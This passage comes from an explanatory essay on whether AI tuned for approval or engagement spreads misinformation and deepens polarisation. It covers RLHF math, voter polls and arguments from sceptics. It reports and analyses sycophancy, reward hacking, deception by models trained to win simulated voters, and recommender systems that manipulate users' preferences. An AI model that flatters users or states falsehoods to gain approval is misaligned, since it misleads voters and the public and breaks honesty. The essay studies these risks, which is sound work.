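# Misinformation and political polarisation as risks of AI systems that sacrifice truthfulness

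## How untruthful AI could misinform and divide the public

People now encounter artificial intelligence in politics when chatbots answer their questions about candidates, when software decides which posts they see, and when others use AI to write and illustrate what they read. Companies tune many of these systems to win approval or hold attention, since both are easy to measure and good for business. Some researchers worry that systems tuned this way come to produce whatever pleases or persuades, even when it is untrue, and that people believe it, leaving the public less well informed and more divided.

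In an early account of this risk, *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues described future systems that choose whichever coherent statement best meets some criterion, such as being most likely to close a sale. They argued that if truth is not among the criteria, such a system could do a lot of damage without any intention to deceive, and that a single system could tell personalised falsehoods to millions of people.

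### Four links

The worry runs through machine learning, then psychology, then politics, and it is easier to judge in pieces:

1. Developers or operators optimise a system for a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in (ratings, clicks) for what they or the public actually want.
2. The system's output becomes less truthful as a result.
3. People who meet that output come to hold false beliefs, or more extreme ones.
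4. Enough people do so, and in such a pattern, that the public as a whole becomes worse informed or more polarised.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. A company might train its assistant on users' ratings and find that users rate accurate answers highest, in which case training on ratings doesn't make the assistant less truthful. Or the ratings might reward flattery and make the assistant's output worse, but users might discount its political remarks as they would an advertisement, and so not change their beliefs. Or some people might form false beliefs, but they may be few, their errors may not lean in any one direction, or news coverage may correct them.

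The probability that a chain like this holds falls quickly as links are added. If each of four links had a 70% chance of holding, provided the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 24% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Nobody has measured these probabilities, and each link can hold to varying degrees, so the calculation only illustrates why good evidence for one link does little to establish the others.

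The last link also combines two outcomes, misinformation and division, that can occur separately. If everyone learned the same falsehood from one popular assistant, the public would be worse informed but more united on that point. Two parties can also become more divided over values while both have accurate beliefs about the facts.

Even without a badly chosen training objective, AI-written falsehoods can reach the public, because someone can instruct a model to write false stories.

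### Three routes to the public

An *assistant*, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, writes its own statements in reply to a question. The AI summaries that search engines now print above their results are also in this category. Checking whether an assistant is truthful means checking its answers, and critics fear that assistants are optimised for the user's approval as a proxy for truth.

A *ranking system* sorts other people's posts and videos on a platform such as Facebook or TikTok. It often puts at the top the ones it predicts will draw the most *engagement*, meaning measured attention and activity such as clicks, replies, watch time and return visits. If false posts draw more engagement than true ones and the system ranks them higher as a result, the feed can mislead people even though the system writes nothing itself.

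People also *make content with AI*, such as articles, images, cloned voices and doctored video. The person chooses the aim, and the model may be doing exactly what its user asked.

These routes overlap. In late October 2026, fact-checkers at the news agency AFP debunked a clip, probably altered with AI, in which a supposed former student accused a Senate candidate in Texas of sexual misconduct. The accusation was unfounded and bore the hallmarks of a Russian disinformation campaign. When NewsGuard, an organisation that monitors disinformation, asked AI tools about it, Google's search summary, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation. When AFP asked again after the debunking had spread, the tools cited fact-checkers. Campaigns and *influence operations* (organised, concealed efforts to shift public opinion) now write material specifically so that chatbots will pick it up, according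 to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

### One wrong deadline and five terms

Pennsylvanians who wanted to vote by mail in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 had to request a ballot at least a week before election day. AFP reported that when Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, asked Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash about voting in the state, the model gave 3 November as the request deadline. A voter who waited until that date would have been too late to request a ballot.

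*Truthfulness* means stating what is true and not stating what is false. Gemini's answer was untruthful because the date was wrong, regardless of what happened inside the model. *Honesty* means stating what one believes. If the model had stored the wrong date or just retrieved it from a web page, its answer was honest but false. If it had the right date and gave another, the answer was dishonest.

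Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as the standard for AI because people can check a statement against the world without first settling what it means for a model to believe something. They also note that if training rewards false statements, it can produce a system that believes them and so passes every test of honesty. However, a truthful answer can still mislead. For example, an answer that gave only the date by which completed ballots must arrive could mislead a voter who had not yet requested one.

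*Misinformation* is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone intends to deceive, so Gemini's wrong deadline counts as misinformation once people read it. *Disinformation* is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. If a campaign worker who knows the real deadline posts the wrong one, hoping the other party's voters will miss it, her post is disinformation, even if it matches Gemini's answer word for word.

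*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. For example, a voter might say he is fairly sure he can wait until election day to request his ballot, and an assistant might tell him he is right, even though it gives the correct deadline to anyone who asks neutrally. Because sycophantic answers change with the user's apparent opinion, researchers can test for sycophancy by asking the same question with and without a hint of what the user thinks.

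Nothing in the Pennsylvania case points to sycophancy. Gemini's mistake may well have been an ordinary error of the kind language models have always made. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, would repeat popular misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and Evans and colleagues attributed this to imitation of common human errors. A count of wrong answers alone therefore can't show that training for approval caused them.

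### How a model learns what people prefer

Chatbots begin as models that predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. That makes them fluent but not especially helpful, so developers train them further. The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, which goes roughly like this:

1. **People compare answers.** The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person marks the one they prefer. Developers collect many thousands of these choices.
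2. **Developers fit a reward model.** This is a second model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a score. Developers adjust it until the answers people preferred generally score higher than the ones they passed over. It can then estimate which answers people would like among those that nobody has rated.
3. **Developers train the chatbot against the reward model.** The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which might otherwise settle on strange answers that score well and that no person would actually want.

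Nowhere in those steps does anyone have to check a fact. Truth gets in only through the preferences of the people comparing answers. If they look up the Pennsylvania deadline, the right date wins and training pushes the model towards it. If they go by tone, a wrong date in a warm and confident answer can win instead. (For arithmetic or computer code, developers can have a program check the result and reward correctness directly. Most political questions offer no such check.)

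Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make an AI system more or less truthful, depending on what people reward. Evans and colleagues list it among the methods that could improve truthfulness, with people judging whether answers are true. They warn instead about training on signals such as clicks on headlines or advertisements, which could select for falsehoods without the developers knowing.

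### Measuring division

Political scientists distinguish *issue polarisation*, the distance between groups' positions on policy questions, from *affective polarisation*, which is dislike and distrust of the other political side.

Researchers measure issue polarisation with attitude scales. A survey might ask where people stand on voting by mail, from 1 (only for those who cannot reach a polling place) to 7 (the state posts a ballot to every voter), and researchers then calculate the gap between the two parties' average answers. They usually measure affective polarisation with a *feeling thermometer*, on which people rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Researchers subtract each person's rating of the other party from the rating of their own, then average the differences.

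The two measures can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Party A's average position on voting by mail (1–7) | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Party B's average position | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| **Issue gap** | **3.0** | **2.0** |
| Average warmth towards own party (0–100) | 74 | 73 |
| Average warmth towards the other party | 36 | 23 |
| **Affective gap** | **38** | **50** |

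The parties have moved closer on the policy, but their supporters like each other much less. Measuring only one of these changes would give a misleading picture of polarisation.

AI can change people's views without dividing the public. Suppose a chatbot moved everyone half a point towards postal ballots, so that Party A went from 5.5 to 6.0 and Party B from 2.5 to 3.0. Everyone's view would have changed, and Party A's supporters would have become more extreme, but the gap between the parties would still be 3.0. To show that AI divides the public, an experiment therefore has to measure who moved in which direction.

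### How many people ask AI about news and politics

About half of American adults (49%) used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), by the US polling organisation Pew Research Center. Far fewer use them for news. In August, 15% got news from a chatbot at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, and only 3% did so often, while 59% got news at least sometimes from social media and 70% from search engines, according to Pew's *Where Americans are getting their news in the digital age* (2026). Even fewer (8%) were using chatbots for information about the midterms in mid-October, according to Pew's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). Of those users, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood, 71% wanted to check something they had heard elsewhere, and 40%, or roughly 3% of all adults, wanted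 suggestions on how to vote. After the vote, 1% named a chatbot as their main source for the results, compared with 16% for social media and 29% for television, according to Pew's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (2026).

The National Conference on Citizenship, a nonpartisan group, found a much larger share than Pew's 8%, with two in five Americans saying they had used AI tools to search for election information, AFP reported. The wording may account for part of the gap. Pew asked specifically about chatbots and the 2026 elections, whereas "AI tools" could include search summaries, which many people see without opening a chatbot. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that 60% of US adults read these summaries. Pew's 8% is probably best read as the share who deliberately go to a chatbot about an election, with a larger and less certain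 number coming across AI answers incidentally.

Figures abroad are similar. The Reuters Institute, Oxford's journalism research centre, found in *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) that 10% of people across the countries studied used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, and 1% called AI their main source. Use was higher among the youngest respondents (17%) and among people on the far left and far right (16% and 15%), which the institute explains partly by their greater interest in news. Ranking systems reach many more people, because social media and video networks are now the most common way to get online news, used by 54% of respondents across 48 markets, according to the institute.

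AI can reach people without convincing them, and many say they are wary. In a poll by AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about half of US adults (49%) had little or no confidence that information from chatbots or AI search results is reliable. Chatbot users are more trusting than non-users. In the Reuters Institute data, 44% of users trust news from chatbots, against 17% of non-users. Because distrust is concentrated among people who don't use chatbots, it offers less protection than it first appears to.

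### Where people disagree

Some people think the harm comes from optimising AI for approval and engagement, because this favours whatever pleases or grips people, whether or not it is true. Others think the danger is overstated because most people encounter little AI-made falsehood, are hard to persuade, and may learn more from an assistant than from the sources they would otherwise use. A third group thinks the danger comes from the people who direct AI, such as governments, campaigns and company owners, who can use a system for deception regardless of the objective its developers trained it on.

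## The case that optimising for approval and engagement does the damage

Researchers who blame the training objective argue that when people reward statements for being pleasing or gripping, some falsehoods will earn more reward than the truth, and a system trained on those rewards will produce more such falsehoods. They don't claim that developers set out to mislead anyone.

Evans and colleagues call such statements "lies". They define an AI "lie" as a false statement that has been strongly selected to benefit the speaker, with little or no selection for truth. The AI need not disbelieve the statement, as a person who lies does. Suppose a news site uses a program that tries several headlines for each story and is trained to write more like the ones that draw the most clicks. If "Mayor hid crime figures" draws more clicks than "Mayor publishes crime figures late", the program will drift towards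 accusations, even if it can barely tell which headlines are false. The owner asked for clicks and may never have thought about how the program would get them. Evans and colleagues expect that the owner would find out in practice, but would have little incentive to fix the problem while traffic was rising.

Evans and colleagues think this becomes more dangerous as systems get better at choosing what to say. GPT-3's errors did little harm because they served no purpose, and few were both believable and important. A more capable system could tell experts the truth and state a falsehood only to people who know little about the subject, so the people who could expose the falsehood would never see it. Evans and colleagues accept that better selection often favours truth, because true information is useful, but they think enough cases remain in which a well-chosen falsehood works better.

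### How a slight preference becomes a habit

For an assistant that developers train with RLHF, a short calculation shows how much people have to like a falsehood before training makes it common. The reward model usually relies on the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula for predicting which of two things people will choose:

P(a beats b) = σ(r_a − r_b)

P(a beats b) is the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b, and r_a and r_b are the two answers' scores, or rewards. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), where e is about 2.718, turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Developers observe only the raters' choices, so they infer the scores by using the formula in reverse. If answer a wins a share p of the comparisons, the estimated difference in scores is ln(p/(1 − p)), where ln is the natural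 logarithm.

For the training that follows, with its penalty for drifting, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the goal as maximising this quantity:

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the trained assistant, or more exactly the probability it gives to each possible answer, and π_ref is the same for the assistant before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref and is zero if they are identical. β sets the price of moving, so a small β lets the assistant go a long way in pursuit of reward. The best possible π is

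π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where y is any answer, r(y) is its reward, exp(z) means e to the power z, and ∝ means "proportional to" (one divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1).

To see why, imagine moving a sliver of probability onto answer y. That earns r(y) in reward and costs β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) in penalty, plus a constant that is the same for every answer. At the optimum, the gain minus the cost has to be equal for all answers, since otherwise one could do better by moving probability from one answer to another. Setting r(y) − β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives the formula. With only two answers, it reduces to

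new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap/β)

In a hypothetical case, a user wrongly believes that crime in his city has doubled and asks an assistant what the mayor did wrong. One answer corrects him, and the other agrees and lists the mayor's mistakes. Raters who know the crime figures pick the false answer 10% of the time. Raters who don't know them go by tone and pick it 65% of the time.

If 20% of raters know the figures, the false answer wins 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 65% = 54% of comparisons. That is a reward gap of only ln(0.54/0.46), or about 0.16. Suppose the assistant gave the false answer 20% of the time before training (odds of 0.25) and that β is 0.05. Training multiplies the odds by exp(0.16/0.05), or about 25, to roughly 6.2, so the assistant now gives the false answer about 86% of the time.

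| Raters who know the fact | Comparisons the false answer wins | Reward gap | False answers after training, β = 0.05 | False answers after training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.5% | 0.38 | 99.8% | 35% |
| 20% | 54% | 0.16 | 86% | 26% |
| 27.3% | 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 48.5% | −0.06 | 7% | 18% |

The break-even share of informed raters is about 27%. Slightly above that share, the training nearly eliminates the falsehood, while slightly below it, the same training turns an occasional mistake into the usual answer. The change is abrupt because dividing by a β of 0.05 has the same effect as raising the odds in favour of the winning answer to the 20th power, and (0.54/0.46)^20 is about 25. Under the weaker training in the last column, a slight majority for the false answer has only a slight effect.

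The example assumes that only two answers exist, that nobody looks anything up, that the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly and that training reaches the exact optimum. It also treats the question in isolation, whereas a real reward model carries over what it learned from other questions. Ratings on those questions could teach it to favour corrections here if the raters were well informed, or agreement if they were flattered. The percentages are made up, and what counts as a small β depends on the scale of the rewards. The result also depends on how often the assistant gave the false answer to begin with. A starting rate of 1% would rise to about 20%, while a rate of 0% would stay at 0%.

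*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version. Training makes an assistant agree more with a false belief exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections, using an average that gives extra weight to very high rewards. When there are many possible answers, agreement can win most comparisons without becoming more common, because a few corrections that win by a wide margin can outweigh many that lose narrowly. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger β there means stronger training.)

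They also measured how often publicly available reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions, added hints of a wrong belief, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The agreeing responses got a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As they increased the number of answers to choose from, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

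That is good evidence for the mechanism, but it also means that pushing harder for reward made the answers to most of the questions more truthful. The questions came largely from quizzes and tests of common misconceptions, so the share could be quite different for contested political claims.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the people who ask the questions also judge the answers, since people with a misconception will tend to prefer an answer that shares it. If the developer in the invented case relied on ratings from users who believe that crime has doubled, none of the raters would know the fact, so they would prefer the false answer in 65% of comparisons. With β at 0.05, the assistant would then almost always give that answer.

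In these cases the reward model accurately predicts what raters like. The problem is the raters' preferences, so collecting more ratings from the same people wouldn't help. Wang and colleagues describe a further problem, an instance of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a higher score usually means a better answer. Strong training then pushes the assistant towards answers unlike any that people rated. The reward model's predictions are poor for these answers, and superficial features such as length or an authoritative tone can decide the score.

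### Systems that change their users

In written evidence to the US Senate, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that ranking systems on social media change people's preferences as well as adapting to them. What a person clicks on depends on his tastes and opinions, and what he sees can gradually change those. If his clicks are predictable, the system can more easily choose things he will click on. Russell argued that a system that maximises clicks over a long period will therefore learn to make its users more predictable. He added that people with extreme views are probably more predictable than moderates. If so, we should expect more polarisation even though the system has no political preference.

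Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone sees 100 posts a day. If the feed shows her a varied mix, she clicks on 30. If it shows her only angry partisan posts, she clicks on 25 a day for the first ten days, then acquires a taste for them and clicks on 40. Over 100 days she clicks on 3,000 posts in the varied feed or 3,850 in the partisan one (10 × 25 + 90 × 40). A system that maximises today's clicks will keep showing her the varied feed, while one that maximises the total over 100 days will show her the partisan feed and change her tastes. The argument therefore depends on how far ahead the system optimises.

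Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) formalised this idea in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. In their model, users' preferences change in response to what the system shows them, and an item's value depends on how well it matches their current preferences. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them or because strong tastes produce more engagement than mild ones. The usual engagement score measures only the match, so a system could completely overwrite what someone wanted and still score well, as long as that person stayed engaged. In a simulation, a system trained for long-term engagement made users' preferences converge on a single point, whereas under a random feed they drifted the other way and stayed more spread out. A system that considered only immediate engagement pushed preferences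 in the same direction as the long-term one, but less strongly.

The simulation supports Russell's claim that feeds have an incentive to change people. It gives less support to his claim about division, because users who all end up at the same position have become more alike. Polarisation requires at least two predictable positions, far apart, and a system that pushes each person towards the nearer one. That is plausible in a country with two angry parties, but it is an extra assumption.

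Russell acknowledged that his argument rested on theory and simulations, and on common sense for the step from predictability to extremism. He told the senators that the platforms' secrecy made large-scale tests impossible. He is more tentative in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, writing only that the effect "may be contributing to" polarisation and extremism. He presents click-maximising feeds there as perhaps the clearest example of the general mistake of giving a machine a fixed objective when people can seldom write down everything they want.

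*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) suggests that ranking systems could come to change users over the long run even if few platforms trained them to plan months ahead. Engineers repeatedly retrain a system, adjust its settings and keep the versions that do best for the company. This could favour versions that have such long-run effects, even if each one optimises only for the next click. Several platforms also seemed to be considering a move to long-term metrics, originally in part to reduce clickbait.

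Angry feeds also have a simpler possible explanation. If partisan posts get more clicks from the first day, a system that optimises only for that day's clicks will show them, even with no incentive to change users. People might become more extreme in either case, but the remedy would differ. Shortening the period over which the system optimises would help if Russell is right, but not if outrage is simply popular.

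### Why companies would keep doing it

A company that saw its assistant flattering people, or its feed enraging them, could change what the system is optimised for. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) explains why it might not. Companies, candidates and influencers compete for audiences to gain money, votes or attention. If they deceive people to win, the public bears most of the harm, and those responsible pay only if a court finds them liable. Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders a *negative externality*, and expect markets to produce too much of whatever causes it, as with pollution.

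Suppose two companies offer equally accurate assistants and have 50 million users each. If one makes its assistant more flattering, it takes 10 million users from the other. If the second then does the same, it wins them back. Whatever its rival does, each company has more users if it flatters (60 million instead of 50, or 50 instead of 40). Both therefore do it and end up with the 50 million users they started with, while the public is worse informed. El and Zou call this a race to the bottom. They trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and in most cases deceptive or inflammatory content increased along with success.

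The argument depends on users preferring the flattering assistant and staying with it, which is more likely with some falsehoods than others. If an assistant gets a tax deadline wrong, the user pays a fine, blames the assistant and perhaps switches. If it wrongly tells him that the mayor doubled the crime rate, he may never find out. His own vote is very unlikely to decide the election, so even voting on that belief does him almost no harm. Competition could therefore make assistants more accurate about tax and less accurate about politics.

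According to Evans and colleagues, the constraints on human liars are also weaker for AI systems. Laws against false statements often require an intention to deceive, which is hard to attribute to a program. A program has no reputation to lose, and its owner can plausibly call a falsehood an accident. A company could also use an automated system to lie on a large scale without hiring many people, any of whom might go to the press. Evans and colleagues concluded that AI needs stricter truthfulness standards than people do.

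Companies whose AI systems are accurate suffer as well. If people can't tell true AI statements from false ones, those who stop believing the false ones will also stop believing many of the true ones, including those from these companies.

### Why division should follow

Those who expect division as well as error point out that approval and engagement depend on who is in the audience.

Agreement with users is the most direct way this could happen. Raters may prefer answers that endorse whatever the user seems to think, so the bias in their ratings need not lean towards either side of a debate, as Shapira and colleagues note. A reward model can then favour one answer for a user who believes postal voting fraud is rampant and the opposite answer for a user who believes it never happens, and an assistant trained on those rewards would agree with both.

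It could do so without stating anything false, by telling the first user about every proven case of fraud and the second about every audit that found none. Evans and colleagues describe a broader ideal of truthfulness that would rule this out, but they consider that ideal too vague to enforce.

Outrage changes how people feel about the other party more than it changes their views on policy. A post about something disgraceful the other party did gives people a reason to click, reply and share, and flatters them by implying that their own side would never do such a thing. After El and Zou trained a model to win simulated votes, its campaign messages included a line about "the radical progressive left's assault on our constitution". If rhetoric like that wins engagement, affective polarisation should grow faster than issue polarisation.

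The process could also reinforce itself. In the example of the crime figures, if flattering answers reduced the share of raters who know the truth from 30% to 20%, a model that had rarely given the false answer would usually give it after the next round of training.

I think the weakest step in this argument is the one from agreeing with people to changing their views. If an AI tells someone who rates his support for postal voting at 6 out of 7 that he is right, he may stay at 6. Agreement drives the parties apart only if it pushes people further than they would have gone alone, or replaces conversations and news that would have brought them closer together.

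### What would refute it

Testing whether optimising for approval and engagement causes the damage requires comparing systems that differ in little besides what they are optimised for. A finding that chatbots are more accurate than social media wouldn't refute the claim, because the same chatbots might be even more accurate if they weren't trained for approval.

One could test the argument about assistants by training two copies of a model, one on users' approval and one on checked accuracy, and asking both about contested facts. The argument would fail at its first step if the copy trained on approval were no less truthful, provided this held for the kinds of ratings and the strength of training that companies use. It would also fail if raters reliably preferred corrections on political questions, since training on their approval would then make falsehoods rarer.

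Even if optimising for approval makes assistants less truthful, it may not deepen political division. To test whether it does, researchers could give people on both sides either an agreeable chatbot or a neutral one for some weeks, then measure the gap between the sides. If the gap grew no more with the agreeable chatbot than with the neutral one, that would be evidence against such an effect.

An obvious way to test Russell's argument on feeds is to randomly assign some people to a feed ranked for engagement and others to one that isn't, then compare their attitudes months later. If there were no difference, his argument would look wrong for that platform and period. His supporters could reasonably answer that the change takes years, or that engagement ranking affects what politicians and newspapers publish and so reaches people in both groups. But they should then say what other evidence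 would test the argument, such as a comparison of whole regions or countries that adopted such feeds at different times.

Customers' choices can test the economic argument. If people who try both a flattering assistant and a more accurate one tend to stay with the accurate one, even for political questions, a company that refuses to flatter is unlikely to lose many customers to rivals that do.

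## The case that the danger is overstated

People who think the danger is overstated give two main, independent reasons. Some say the public can already find more falsehood than it wants, so a larger supply will change little. Others, who think social media has done harm, say chatbots draw people towards moderate, well-founded views and may undo some of that harm.

### Demand for falsehood

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) concluded that three common fears about generative AI were overblown: that it would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and tailor it to each reader.

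Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that a larger supply of misinformation misleads more people only if some people want misinformation and can't find it. False stories are already free and plentiful, and many go unnoticed. The average internet user sees very few of them. A small group of very active users consumes most, and these users tend to distrust institutions or to be strong partisans. They want support for a broad story, such as that elections are rigged, and many existing falsehoods already provide it. Simon, Altay and Mercier also point to conspiracy theories, which are easy to find all over the world but more popular in more corrupt countries. Attention is limited too, so a new false post has to displace something else.

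Falsehoods are unlikely to change many votes if they mostly reach strong partisans. They could still make those partisans dislike the other side more, so the argument is more reassuring about election results than about affective polarisation.

The argument is also weaker where false stories are scarce. A false story about a presidential candidate is one of thousands, but one about a county school board candidate may be the only article about her that voters find. The same can happen in a language with few newspapers. Language models can adapt false stories to different languages and local circumstances, according to a survey of the research, *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026). Someone still has to get people to read them, but in a small town one post in a local Facebook group may be enough. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from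 wealthy democracies and that AI could do more harm or more good elsewhere.

On quality, they replied that anyone who wanted a convincing fake picture could already make one in Photoshop. Looking professional can also conflict with looking authentic. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) for the Knight First Amendment Institute, supported this by estimating what each deceptive item would have cost without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. According to the magazine Reason, no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. That is a trivial sum for one fake, but a thousand different fakes at $300 each would cost $300,000, which would deter many people who are not deterred by the cost of using AI.

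*Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives a different explanation for why deceptive deepfakes have been less common than many expected. Influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because deception could bring lawsuits or damage their reputations. If fear of these consequences is the main restraint, it won't stop people who run anonymous accounts from abroad.

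Simon, Altay and Mercier add that AI can improve reliable news as well, and that most of what people read is reliable. For misinformation to gain more than reliable content, they say, its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much. For example, suppose someone reads 100 news items a month, 4 of them false. If AI makes reliable items 5% more appealing, she reads 4.8 more of them (5% of 96). To add as many false items, AI would have to make those 120% more appealing (4.8 is 120% of 4), an increase 24 times as large. With 1 false item in 100, the multiple would be 99.

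But this calculation lets every extra true item cancel out a false one. If a voter reads one more false story about a candidate and five more accurate ones about the economy, the balance of her reading has improved, but she may still base her vote on the false story.

The calculation also assumes that most people are safe because they rely on mainstream sources, but an assistant can give falsehoods to people who would never go looking for them. Most of the people who asked chatbots about the American midterms, for example, wanted to check something they had heard. *New sources of inaccuracy* distinguishes human misinformation, which researchers usually attribute to bias, motivated reasoning or deceit, from the falsehoods a language model can produce simply by predicting the next likely word. Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned such errors but put them outside the scope of their paper. They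 saw no clear way for a well-intentioned user's errors to spread widely. But an assistant can give millions of users the same wrong answer without any of them passing it on.

Some sceptics have argued that AI makes it cheaper to write a personalised message but no cheaper to deliver it. Studies of targeted political advertising have mostly found small effects, partly because many people ignore the advertisements. The models of 2023 also had little information about the people they were writing for.

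Conversation weakens this argument, because a chatbot needn't buy data about someone who is telling it his objections. A review of 121 randomised trials, cited in Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, found that AI models are about as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour. In political debates they have often done better than professional debaters who were paid to win, according to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026). Simon, Altay and Mercier had considered chatbots that befriend people online and then feed them falsehoods, but set the possibility aside as speculative. Delivery remains difficult, however, because participants in a trial have agreed to have the conversation, and a campaign would have to find voters willing to do the same.

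Later work has mostly upheld the argument. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, found that the large effects many people had predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen. They think alarm about AI distracts from more serious threats to elections, such as stopping people from voting. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint, predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. It makes exceptions for groups that previously lacked the means to produce propaganda, and for states that control how companies develop AI. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) assessed 24 false claims as having little or no potential for harm because too few people believed them.

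The 2024 elections are a fairly weak test, though. They could rule out a visible upheaval, but not a shift of half a percentage point or growing dislike between parties. Both the models and the way people use them have also changed since.

Better evidence against the demand argument would come from places where AI suddenly made falsehoods easier to produce, such as countries whose languages earlier models wrote badly. If people there began to read and believe more falsehoods, including people with ordinary levels of trust and weak party loyalties, then limited supply must have kept misinformation from spreading further. A rise in false posts alone would not be enough, because most of them would go unread if the demand argument is right.

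### Do assistants moderate opinion?

The claim that chatbots make the public more moderate can be true only if chatbots change minds, which is in tension with the claim that persuasion is difficult. Both claims can be true if people ignore unsolicited messages but listen to an adviser they have chosen, though in that case they will also listen when the adviser is wrong.

The philosopher Dan Williams calls language models "a technocratising force", as Roper (2026) reports in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*. He argues that social media moved influence from experts to the masses, and that language models are moving it back. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, he builds on the journalist Dylan Matthews's idea that such models bring people's views of reality closer together.

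The columnist Hanania (2026) gives several reasons to expect this. Developers train models on a vast range of human writing, with a tilt towards sources that elites consider credible, so people who would never read the same newspaper may get similar answers. Users pay for accuracy because they also rely on the assistant for homework, travel plans or a leaking car. An assistant that is useful in these ways earns trust, which carries over to politics, and it can answer a conspiracy theorist's hundredth question without losing patience. (In experiments, conversations with chatbots have in fact reduced belief in conspiracy theories.)

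Hanania also thinks market competition discourages political slant. Google's Gemini was widely mocked when it produced pictures of black Nazis, after Google had told it to make its images more diverse. Elon Musk's attempt to make his chatbot Grok "anti-woke" led it to imitate Nazi accounts, and he abandoned the experiment. According to Hanania, few people would choose a worse assistant for its politics, just as few Republicans use a right-wing alternative to Amazon.

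He cites a preprint by the economist Thomas Renault and colleagues on about 1.7 million posts on X in which users asked Grok or a rival, Perplexity, to check a claim. Republican-leaning accounts were more likely to ask, and the chatbots were more likely to find Republicans' claims untrue. If Musk wanted Grok to favour his own side, it was not doing so reliably. However, the study does not show whether anyone believed the chatbots' answers.

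Both of the failures in Hanania's account were conspicuous. He himself says that Grok still leans subtly to the right, so the market has evidently tolerated a smaller slant. The market also cannot punish political errors that users never discover.

Evidence is mixed on whether users value accuracy over flattery. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites research in which users trusted and preferred sycophantic chatbots, and other research in which they gave higher ratings to conversations that risked leading them towards false beliefs. But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) instructed an already sycophantic chatbot to be even more sycophantic, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. Users may want some flattery but dislike a lot of it, in which case competition would prevent the most blatant sycophancy while keeping the milder kind.

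### An attempt to measure moderation

In "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite" (*Financial Times*, 28 March 2026), the journalist John Burn-Murdoch tried to measure whether chatbots guide people away from extremes. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), his analysis used the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. He concluded that chatbots would nudge people towards more moderate positions that were closer to those of experts.

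James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist and a severe critic of the analysis, described its method in UnHerd (2026). By his account, Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users, and gave half of them political opinions drawn from the survey data. These simulated users then discussed politics with well-known chatbots. To estimate how far each would move, Burn-Murdoch combined the user's first position with the chatbot's:

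new position = 0.8 × user's position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

If that description is right, the formula almost guarantees the result. Take two users at 6 and 2 on a seven-point scale, four points apart:

| Chatbot's positions when talking to each | Users' new positions | New gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 (the same to both) | 5.6 and 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 and 3 (leaning towards each user) | 5.8 and 2.2 | 3.6 |
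| 6 and 2 (agreeing fully with each) | 6.0 and 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 7 and 1 (going further than each) | 6.2 and 1.8 | 4.4 |

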